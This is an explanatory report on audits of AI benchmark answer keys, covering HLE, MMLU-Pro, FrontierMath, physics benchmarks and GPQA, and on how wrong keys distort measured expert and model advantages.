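By 2026 models had improved enough for researchers to use them more widely as reviewers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a study from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, used language models to look for three flaws in multiple-choice questions: appearing word for word online, having an answer that someone could guess from the options alone, and breaking any of 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. These checks do not establish whether the recorded answer is correct, although one rule requires a question to have only one right answer.

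The researchers tested the judges against 8,042 human judgments before relying on them. The best judge of writing flaws agreed with people on 82% of judgments about research benchmarks (kappa 0.53). In judging whether an item appears online, the best combination of model and search engine agreed with people 71% of the time (kappa 0.44). This moderate agreement is good enough to compare benchmarks but not to judge a single question.

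They then sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The judges found 45% of the MMLU sample online, and 64% of the sample broke at least two writing rules, which was fewer than average. Benchmarks drawn from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated by machine, some of which broke two or more rules in over 90% of questions. Using professionally written exams gave MMLU better-written questions, but some of them may have been in models' training data. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the judges found online and 75% on the others.

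Removing questions with two or more writing flaws from all 12 benchmarks slightly changed the ranking of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and GPT-5 fell from first to second. In a control repeated 100 times, Balepur and colleagues removed the same number of questions at random, and Gemini still rose one place on average scores. This control makes their evidence on rankings stronger than the 2024 comparison, but the remaining effect is small.

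They ran the same checks on two revised versions of MMLU. The ten models they tested averaged 79% on a sample of the original and 81% on MMLU-Redux. The 30-point jumps in virology are therefore exceptional, and over the whole test the faults lowered these models' average score by about two points.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with additional wrong options written by a language model. Average accuracy fell to 63%, as intended. But the judges found implausible wrong options in 17% of its questions, compared with 7% in MMLU, and supposedly wrong options that were correct in 22%, compared with 10%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", and the language model added "does not change" as a wrong option. The key is unchanged and still correct, but a physicist who picks the new option, which is also correct,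 will lose the mark.

The judges probably overstate how often questions have more than one correct option. They found extra correct options in 10% of MMLU questions, while Gema and colleagues' annotators found them in 1.54%. If the judges are about equally lenient or strict with both tests, the doubling from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more informative than either percentage. Some of the increase may come from MMLU-Pro having more options, since each added option could also be correct. Gema and colleagues also found that errors from the original MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro.

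Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, with a list of the writing flaws in each question, and asked the models to correct them. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original did not.

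## What audits of Humanity's Last Exam and other expert-level benchmarks found

Auditors of MMLU can often compare its answer keys with an original exam. HLE has no such exam, so its auditors need other evidence, such as published research or a second expert's solution. Five groups published audits of HLE or similar expert-written tests between July 2025 and September 2026. They reported error rates from 18% to 60%, but did not all count the same thing. For instance, one group counted keys that published papers contradict, while another counted every question with a missing assumption.

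### Chemistry and biology keys against published papers

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE in July 2025 after finding some of its questions puzzling. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and some independent specialists to compare the answers, and the reasoning the question writers supplied, with peer-reviewed papers.

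FutureHouse announced that papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, or about 93 questions. In Ríos's rounded figures for the whole set, papers contradicted 30% of the answers and supported 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

FutureHouse reported a margin of error of ±3.7 percentage points for the 29% figure. The usual formula for a random sample of 321 gives about 5 points, so FutureHouse must have calculated the margin differently. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that the agent or a specialist misread a paper.

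The Decoder described the 29% as incorrect or misleading answers, which slightly overstates the evidence. A key can contradict a paper because the paper is out of date, and HLE accepted questions based on its contributors' unpublished research. Even so, cases where the contributor knew better than the literature should be rare, so most of the contradicted keys are probably wrong or at least badly worded.

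One of FutureHouse's examples looks like a clear error in the answer key. The question asks for the "beyond-use date" (the time limit for use) of a single-dose ampule, a small sealed drug container, after opening in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, and the question writer's solution cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules, which staff must use immediately, and an independent expert agreed with this reading.

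FutureHouse also found a possible source of the mistake, an easily misunderstood slide in a presentation on the California pharmacy board's website. FutureHouse says research agents that search the web often repeat the error and so match the incorrect answer key.

The noble-gas example is harder to classify. The question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists consider it too reactive to be noble, and that published lists of the noble gases' shares of terrestrial matter, including one from 2002, omit it. The question's author could reply that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, and that with only five atoms it is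 the rarest of them. A chemist who excluded oganesson would probably answer radon. The dispute is over what counts as a noble gas and as terrestrial matter, so the fault lies more in the question's wording than in its key.

In another case FutureHouse found no support for the key, which is weaker evidence than a contradiction. The key says that researchers have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feeding on nectar, and the author's solution mentions several papers that report this. FutureHouse found none. It did find a study that examined the stomachs of dead insects from the wider group that includes snakeflies and found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. FutureHouse conceded that someone might have seen a snakefly take nectar once and recorded it somewhere hard to search, but argued that such an answer still fails HLE's requirement of a single correct answer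 that experts accept.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which it thought had produced trick questions that confused even the people who wrote them. It also released a set of 149 questions, 46% of the original 321, that its tools and its specialists had both approved.

### The organisers' own re-check

Phan and colleagues responded in September 2025 by revising their paper. They had asked experts to review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. They considered this normal for a difficult test, noting that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. The rate rose to 25% when they flagged every question on which at least one expert dissented, a rule they described as close to FutureHouse's method.

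The share of questions an audit flags depends on how many experts must object. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15% of the keys are wrong and three experts review each question independently. Each expert spots a wrong key 70% of the time and mistakenly disputes a correct one 10% of the time. If at least two experts must object, they flag 14% of the questions. If one objection is enough, they flag 38%, because one mistaken expert can then flag a correct key.

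The organisers' figure rose by much less, from 18% to 25%. This suggests that their reviewers mostly objected to the same questions, either because the answer keys were wrong or because the reviewers shared an interpretation that differed from the question author's.

FutureHouse's rate is between about 25% and 33% once its margin of error is included, so the single-dissenter figure is near the bottom of that range. The two groups also used different evidence. Experts who rely on general knowledge may approve a wrong key because it sounds right, which lowers the rate, while an agent that misses an obscure paper may reject a correct key, which raises it. The organisers also included health questions, and their figure measures disagreement, so some of the disputed keys may be correct.

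### HLE-Verified

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, including its Qwen language model team, published *HLE-Verified* in February 2026. They examined all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several language models then made eight attempts at the question, and a program compared their answers with the key. Specialists inside the company weighed both kinds of evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they judged the wording and the answer sound and saw no serious ambiguity. They kept 668 questions, or 27%. The team required positive evidence that a question was correct, not just the absence of a known fault, so 27% is not an estimate of the share of HLE questions that are sound.

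In the second stage, two teams of specialists worked independently on each question that seemed repairable. They corrected the wording first if necessary, then the solution, then the answer, and were not supposed to change what the question tested. Language models generated further proposed repairs, and the company's own specialists chose or assembled the final version. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought reviewers could determine what was correct. It revised 1,143 questions and left 689 unresolved, noting the source of the doubt in each and the expertise needed to settle it.

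The team also reported the share of original keys that were valid in each subject, counting only the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage. The share was 67% in chemistry, 65% in computer science, 60% in mathematics, and 59% in biology and medicine. In mathematics, 37% of the keys were wrong, as were 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% were valid, but the reviewers marked most of the rest as uncertain. These are not error rates for HLE as a whole, because they exclude the 668 questions with the soundest keys.

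The team counted a question as revised if it had changed the wording, the answer key or the written solution, which graders never see, so 1,143 revisions does not mean 1,143 wrong keys. Solutions were faulty more often than keys. In mathematics, for example, 66% of the solutions in the doubtful group were invalid, compared with 37% of the keys. Some wording changes were also minor. In computer science, almost all the wording faults involved notation or formatting.

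A rough estimate from the published scores is that about 560 text-only questions had revisions that could have changed a mark, though the team did not publish a count. The team tested models on all the text-only questions, and separately on those whose wording or key it had revised. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 7.8 ÷ 29.9, or 26%, of that set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, 24% for one and 29% for another. About 86% of HLE's questions have no image, and 26% of these is about 560 questions. Some of the 560 had changes only to their wording, so the number of wrong keys among them must be smaller.

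One published correction is debatable. It changed the answer to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft to expect the larger model to accept if, as a test, the same model does both jobs. The author answered "less than 1", because graphics processors carry out the two calculations slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the test might prefer the original. The revisers classified the original answer as incorrect, but in effect they chose between two readings of the question.

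Other corrections are less open to doubt. In one medical question, the author had attributed a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles) to damage in the reticular formation. The revisers changed the location to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

The models gained between 8 and 12 points on the full set, as this table of accuracy before and after the revision shows.

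| Model | All text-only questions | Questions with revised wording or key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

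(The paper's text gives slightly different gains for some models, such as 10.8 points for DeepSeek instead of 11.5.) The order of the models did not change, except that the revision separated two that had tied. Some gaps narrowed, and DeepSeek went from 5 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to less than 2. On this evidence, HLE's errors were misleading about how much the models knew, but not about which one knew most.

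The errors also made the models look overconfident. The team calculated each model's calibration error, which is larger when the model's stated confidence in its answers is further from its actual accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Many of its confident answers that the original keys had marked wrong matched the new keys.

The gains may overstate how much the keys improved, because the team used language models to propose repairs and to check the results. A mistake that several models share could have influenced a new key and raised those models' scores. The team treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to specialists, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

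### The physics audit

Physics was one of the subjects in which Alibaba's reviewers were most often uncertain. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Yale University, had physicists check questions from six physics benchmarks. The group had noticed that models scored poorly on such benchmarks, while physicists who used the models reported strong results. Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for the other three, which are the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and magnets) and CritPt (research-level problems from many areas).

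The group excluded the 28 of HLE's 230 physics questions that include images. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, up to five attempts at each of the remaining 202 and stopped as soon as the grader accepted an answer. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 questions, and only these went to reviewers. The group chose questions from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics in a similar way, but gave the model only one attempt at each question in the last two. Across the four sets, the grader accepted an answer to 252 questions, which nobody audited, and rejected the answers to 250.

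Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 cases in their own areas. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, and gave each case one of three labels. A model error meant that the question and reference solution were sound and the model was wrong. A grader error meant that the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. A benchmark error meant that the reference solution was wrong or the question was ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, even if the model's answer was also wrong.

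| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The benchmarks behind these totals differ greatly. Nearly all the grader errors come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare formulas. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the program gave no credit. HLE uses a language model as its grader and had only four grader errors, so almost all of its errors were in the questions and keys.

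The 86 benchmark errors are 43% of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. Some are certainly errors in the answer key. One question describes four stars as seen by two observers in relative motion and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the apparent angle between two stars. The recorded answer is −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. According to the reviewer, the author had the right algebraic expression and made a mistake in the last step. A first-round HLE reviewer with five minutes could have rejected the recorded answer because it is negative.

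Other benchmark errors involve unanswerable questions. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The key is 33. Ansari and colleagues do not report how many of the 86 HLE cases are wrong keys rather than faulty questions, so 43% is not a key error rate.

The reviewers often disagreed about the cause of a rejection. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose different labels for 56, or 29%, and a third reviewer settled each dispute. In HLE, reviewers disagreed on 24 of the 84 questions that two people checked. Thirteen of these disputes were over whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Even if the final label of "benchmark error" was wrong in all 24 cases, 62 defective questions would remain, or 31% of the 202. This minimum holds only if the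 reviewers were right when they agreed, but the AI's preliminary review may have steered some pairs towards the same conclusion.

The group reviewed the other two expert-written benchmarks differently. For CMT-Benchmark, one specialist per question outlined their own approach without looking at the reference solution, then checked the question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. The specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one.

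The group had no answer keys for CritPt because the benchmark's creators keep them private, so specialists solved the problems themselves. They covered 56 of the 70 problems because the group could not find enough experts for the rest. They found faulty wording in 21, repaired 19 of those and excluded the other two. One CritPt problem is to calculate the energy of a well-known model of magnetism, but its wording doesn't specify which of two standard conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

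### What correction did to the physics scores

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |

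The rise on HLE is the hardest to interpret because the group removed the 86 defective questions instead of correcting them. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86, and removing a model's failures raises its score whatever their cause. Its original score of 47.3% is equivalent to about 95 correct answers out of 202. The same 95 out of 116 would be 82%, so the removal alone could account for the whole rise. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often had the right solution to a question with a wrong key. That is plausible, but a score on corrected versions of all 202 questions would have been better evidence.

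CMT-Benchmark offers a fairer comparison because the specialists checked every question and kept 49 of the 50, and the same grader marked the answers before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 26 points. Part of the rise may come from repairs that supplied missing assumptions, which the model previously had to guess. The group says its repairs did not make the physics easier.

On CritPt the gap is very large. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the specialists' keys on the 56 problems with their original wording, but Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reported 32.3% on all 70 with the official evaluation. The 14 missing problems cannot explain this, because the model would still have scored 66% on the 70 if it had failed all of them. The official keys may be wrong, or the official grader too strict, as the group suspects from its experience with PHYBench. The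 specialists, who were allowed to use AI tools, may also have made some of the same mistakes as the model. Only someone with access to the official keys could determine which explanation matters most. Ansari and colleagues mention that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements, after which its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%. This supports the view that the official scores are too low, though Anthropic tested its own model.

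The three models kept the same order on all three expert-written benchmarks, but on PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from last place to first. The faulty grader probably explains most of this change, because it had penalised correct formulas written in a different form. But the group also dropped 13 questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and the model's final lead over Gemini is only 0.3 points.

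### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, so checking an answer key takes a lot of expert time. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, began with an AI-assisted review. A notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that staff believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

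A new version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, which cover undergraduate to advanced graduate difficulty. In Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, leaving 338.

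Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4 had similar shares of faulty problems, 43% and 38%, but Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, or Epoch may have been less willing to keep those whose answers it could not confirm.

The final 42% is higher than the third that the AI-assisted review flagged. The human reviewers may have found errors that the models missed, or the May figure may have covered only fatal errors while the June figure included smaller ones. Epoch AI does not separate wrong answers from faulty problem statements, so the error rate in the answer key could be well below 42%. Grading mistakes are probably a smaller problem than in PHYBench, because a model submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or a mathematical object.

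The notice does not compare models' scores or rankings on the old and new versions. If all 147 problems had wrong keys, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version. If half of them had wrong keys, the score would have been about 79%. Few outsiders can check the corrections, because Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private.

### The auditors' interests and the published rates

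FutureHouse benefits from a high error rate, which its own literature agent helped to find, and it offered its vetted set as a replacement. HLE's organisers benefit from a low rate because it protects their test's reputation. Alibaba's researchers scored their own company's models in the same study, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and four of the other six models in the table gained more.

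The physics group received a gift from the trading company Jump Trading, and two of its core contributors work there. The company has no obvious reason to want a high or low figure. Two other core contributors, Arman Cohan and John Sous, had earlier helped write a physics benchmark, and the paper ends by calling for new ones.

Epoch AI audited its own test, with funding from OpenAI, which also has exclusive access to some of the problems. OpenAI stands to gain if corrected answer keys raise its models' scores, but a 42% error rate is embarrassing for Epoch, which makes the figure more credible than it would be from a competitor.

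| Audit | Questions covered | Who checked | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, HLE | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | Its literature agent and independent specialists | Peer-reviewed papers contradict the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, HLE | A set in biology, chemistry and health | Experts recruited by the organisers | Experts dispute the key | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
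| *HLE-Verified* | All 2,500 | Outside and in-house specialists, with language models | A repairable fault in the question, solution or key | 46% revised, with another 28% unresolved |
| Ansari and colleagues, HLE physics | 202, of which they reviewed the 98 the model failed | Physics PhD students, with an AI's preliminary review | Wrong key, or an ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete question | 43% |
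| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | One specialist per question | As for HLE physics | 60% |
| Ansari and colleagues, CritPt | 56 of 70 | One specialist per question | Faults in the wording, since the official keys are private | 38% |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | All 350 | An AI-assisted review, then people | Any error that led to a correction or removal | 42% |

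## How a wrong key changes the measured advantage of experts

How far a test misjudges the people who take it depends partly on how experts and non-experts answer the wrongly keyed questions, so an audit's error rate is not enough to measure this, even if it counts only wrong keys. If the key for the number of stereoisomers of 2,3-dichlorobutane is 4, a chemist who correctly answers 3 loses a mark, while one who makes the question writer's mistake gains one.

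### The arithmetic

Four quantities determine a group's score on a test with some wrong keys:

- e is the share of questions whose key is wrong.
- a is the group's accuracy on the soundly keyed questions.
- s is the group's chance of matching the key on a wrongly keyed question.
- c is the group's chance of giving the correct answer on a wrongly keyed question.

An answer that matches a wrong key cannot be correct, so s and c add up to at most 1. Any remainder is the chance of giving some other wrong answer.

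A group earns marks when it correctly answers a question whose key is right, and also when it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its true accuracy excludes those shared wrong answers and includes correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + es

true accuracy = (1 − e)a + ec

The difference between them is e(s − c), so a test flatters a group that matches wrong keys more often than it sees through them. Subtracting the non-experts' difference (N) from the experts' (E) gives the error in the expert advantage:

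measured advantage − true advantage = e[(sE − sN) − (cE − cN)]

The two groups' accuracy on correctly keyed questions cancels out, so the size of the error depends only on how many keys are wrong and how each group answers the questions with wrong keys. Since s − c lies between −1 and 1 for each group, the error can be at most 2e in either direction. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, that limit is 20 percentage points, though realistic errors are smaller.

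The formula also covers questions with no correct option, for which c is 0 in both groups. It doesn't cover ambiguous questions, because they have no single correct answer.

### The same error rate, opposite effects

In a hypothetical test, 10% of the answer keys are wrong. On the questions with correct keys, experts answer 80% correctly and non-experts 40%. On the questions with wrong keys, non-experts guess among four options, so they match the key 25% of the time and choose the right answer 25% of the time. Their measured and true accuracy are therefore both 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 38.5%.

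Suppose the experts share the author's mistakes, perhaps because everyone in the field learned the same rule and forgets the same exception. They match 70% of the wrong keys and answer only 20% of those questions correctly. Suppose instead that the errors are slips any specialist would notice, so the experts match 10% of the wrong keys and answer 70% of those questions correctly.

| | Experts' measured accuracy | Experts' true accuracy | Measured advantage | True advantage |
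|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts share the mistake | 79% | 74% | 40.5 points | 35.5 points |
| Experts know better | 73% | 79% | 34.5 points | 40.5 points |

The test overstates the experts' advantage by 5 points if they share the key's mistakes and understates it by 6 if they know the correct answers. A developer whose audit finds that 10% of the keys are wrong therefore cannot tell whether the true advantage is larger or smaller than the measured one. Someone comparing the two tests would also conclude that experts have a larger lead on the one where their true lead is smaller.

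The two effects can cancel out. If half of the wrong keys are shared mistakes and half are slips that experts notice, the measured advantage is 37.5 points and the true advantage is 38.0. MMLU probably contains both kinds, since its virology key has copying errors and some of its logic errors come from the publisher.

Non-experts don't always guess. FutureHouse traced HLE's wrong answer about drug ampules to a misleading slide online, which a layperson searching the web may also find. Suppose that, on the wrongly keyed questions in the invented test, non-experts match the key 60% of the time and are right 10% of the time, while the experts are not misled. The measured advantage is then 31 points and the true one 42, so the wrong keys reduce the experts' measured lead by more than a quarter.

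Alibaba's revision of HLE provides a measured example, with language models in place of people. On the questions whose wording or key changed, Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 11.1 points before the revision and 1.4 after it. On the full text-only set, Gemini's lead fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. The original version overstated the stronger model's advantage, mainly because Gemini matched the faulty keys more often than DeepSeek (19% against 8%). Some revisions changed only the wording, so these figures are not exact values of s and c.

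### Errors unrelated to expertise

Key errors caused by occasional typing mistakes are unrelated to how hard a question is. Each group is then as likely to be right on the miskeyed questions as on the rest, so c equals a. If a group's wrong answers are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, it matches the wrong key with probability (1 − a)/3.

With the accuracies of the invented test, experts would match 6.7% of such keys and non-experts 20%, so the measured advantage is 34.7 points when the true one is 40. For four-option questions in general, the measured advantage is the true advantage multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. When raters type their own answers, they almost never match a random wrong key, so the multiplier is close to 1 − e. Errors of this kind always make the measured advantage of experts smaller than the true one.

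Wrong keys also limit the score of a rater who knows every answer. This rater matches none of the wrong keys, so their measured accuracy is 1 − e, or 90% on the invented test. A developer who expects near-perfect scores from top specialists might reject them.

On a test with as few wrong keys as MMLU, the measured advantage of experts would shrink only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate for experts is roughly 55 points above their crowdworkers' score. Gema and colleagues estimate that 1.42% of the questions have a wrong recorded answer, and random errors at that rate would reduce the gap by about one point. Even if all the faulty questions that Gema and colleagues counted, 6.49% of the test, had random wrong keys, the gap would shrink by about 5 points.

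### The same problem in medicine and mapping

Other fields have long compared tests with a reference that is sometimes wrong. Doctors judge a new diagnostic test against an older one, and geographers judge a computer's reading of satellite images against labels from human interpreters. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that such comparisons usually understate accuracy when the test's errors are unrelated to the reference's. When the two tend to be wrong on the same cases, the comparison can understate or overstate accuracy, and it overstates accuracy if the overlap is strong.

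Foody simulated an extreme scenario in which a classifier was right only half the time, the reference was wrong on 30% of cases, and the classifier made the same mistake on every one of them. The formula for a single group (e = 0.30, s = 1, c = 0) gives the classifier a measured accuracy of 80%.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a less extreme example, also with constructed numbers. The reference test detects only half of the patients who have typhoid, and the new test detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured detection rate is correct, at 80%. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured rate is 96%, even though the reference test still detects half.

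Statisticians have developed methods for correcting such comparisons. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several on simulated data and found that all performed poorly when the two tests' errors were related. The researchers expected this, because the methods assume unrelated errors. A developer who corrects an expert's score using only the share of wrong keys would have the same problem.

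### When there are only two answers

Some tests of raters use preference labels as the key. The rater sees two answers and has to choose the one that the label marks as better. If the label is wrong and the rater disagrees with it, the rater must have picked the better answer, so c = 1 − s (ignoring ties). The error in the measured advantage then simplifies:

measured advantage − true advantage = 2e(sE − sN)

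The factor of 2 appears because a rater who matches a wrong label gains an undeserved mark and also misses the correct answer. The direction of the bias depends only on which group matches the wrong labels more often. For example, if 10% of a test's labels are wrong, and experts match 60% of them while non-experts match 50%, the measured advantage of experts is 2 percentage points too large. If experts match only 20% and non-experts still match 50%, it is 6 points too small.

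Random errors shrink the experts' measured lead more on two-option questions than on four-option ones, because they multiply the lead by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the measured lead falls by a fifth.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured how far s can differ between test takers, again using models. They looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which consist of preference comparisons. One of these labels favours an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while similar models matched 38%. If a tenth of the labels in a two-answer test were wrong, a difference of that size would inflate Skywork's lead over those models by 8 points.

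Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork's training data, 40 million pairs drawn from public datasets, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned Skywork too closely to them. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Something similar might happen with people if experts who worked under the same guidelines as the labellers picked up the same habits.

### How GPQA's team wrote and checked its questions

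GPQA gave the same questions to experts and non-experts, so it shows which of these quantities a careful team can measure. One of its authors described the work in a post on a New York University site after people on Twitter pointed out a faulty physics question. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments. The writer could then revise the question once before another specialist tried it. Three skilled non-experts also attempted each question.

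The project cost about $120,000, excluding the author's salary, and paid experts almost $100 an hour on average. The author roughly estimates 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert's attempt and 20 minutes for each non-expert's, for a total of two hours per question. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes on average, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. If the estimate for experts is about right, they spent less than half as long on a question as the non-experts did, and their lead would probably have been larger with equal time.

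The experts' comments imply that they answered first and saw the writer's answer afterwards. One comment begins "I made a careless mistake, indeed" and then explains how a solver could have found the right option by elimination.

That comment concerns the criticised physics question, which is about noise in a quantum system. Physicists describe such noise with matrices called Kraus operators. The question treated these operators as belonging to a quantum state, but they describe a process that acts on states. The expert who made the careless mistake liked the question and didn't object to the wording. The next expert did object, but the only round of revision was over, so the error stayed in. According to the post, one of the coefficients was also wrong. A physicist later told the author that general rules about such operators still made it possible to recognise the recorded answer as correct.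 In the terms used for other audits, this is a faulty question with a sound key.

### How 65% became 74%

The experts' measured accuracy of 65% is for the extended set, which is every question the team collected, before any filtering. This set has 546 questions according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. The team read all the experts' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the writer's, the expert had admitted a mistake or described how it happened. These cases are a quarter of the 35% that differed, or about 9 points, and adding them to the 65% gives 74%.

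*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 74% as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions they had identified as flawed. According to the NYU post, the team instead discounted the experts' own slips and left any flawed questions in the remaining 26%. The post is the better source because its author worked on the dataset. By the post's account, 74% is a rough estimate of the share of "objective" questions, meaning those with one answer that specialists accept, rather than the experts' accuracy on good questions.

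The author therefore expects up to about a quarter of the questions in the extended set to contain mistakes, and fewer if some of the unexplained differences are slips that experts did not admit. But 26% is not a firm upper limit, because it is a share of experts' answers, and each question has two. The unexplained differences would affect 26% of the questions if they always came in pairs on the same question, and 52% if they never did. An expert may also concede too readily after reading a confident but wrong explanation.

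A more basic problem is that an expert can agree with a wrong key. The author thinks this is rare, but calls that "just an intuition" and can think of no way to check it except having writers and experts talk through each question together.

The 65% agreement rate doesn't determine how often the writers were right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers (2021)* proves that agreement between annotators puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, provided one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The same reasoning sets no lower limit. Suppose the writers' and experts' mistakes are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer. They would then agree on 65% of questions if the writers were right 95% of the time and the experts 68%, or if both were right 81% of the time. In the first case 5% of the keys would be wrong, and in the second 19%.

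### What GPQA's data leave open

| Quantity | What GPQA's data show |
|---|---|
| Experts' measured accuracy | 65% |
| Non-experts' measured accuracy | 34% |
| Expert mismatches that the expert put down to a slip | 25% |
| Share of wrong keys (e) | A rough estimate that assumes experts rarely agree with a wrong key |
| Each group's accuracy on soundly keyed questions (a) | Not measurable until someone identifies the wrong keys |
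| Each group's behaviour on wrongly keyed questions (s and c) | Not measurable for the same reason |

If an audit identified the wrong keys and established the right answers, the team could re-mark the stored responses and fill in the last three rows. Until then, the measured advantage of 31 points is consistent with a wide range of true advantages. The following figures assume, for illustration, that non-experts guess on wrongly keyed questions and that experts behave as in the invented test. With 10% wrong keys, the true advantage would be 26 points if the experts share the mistakes and 37 if they know the right answers. With 26% wrong keys, it would be 18 points in the first case and about 47 in the second.

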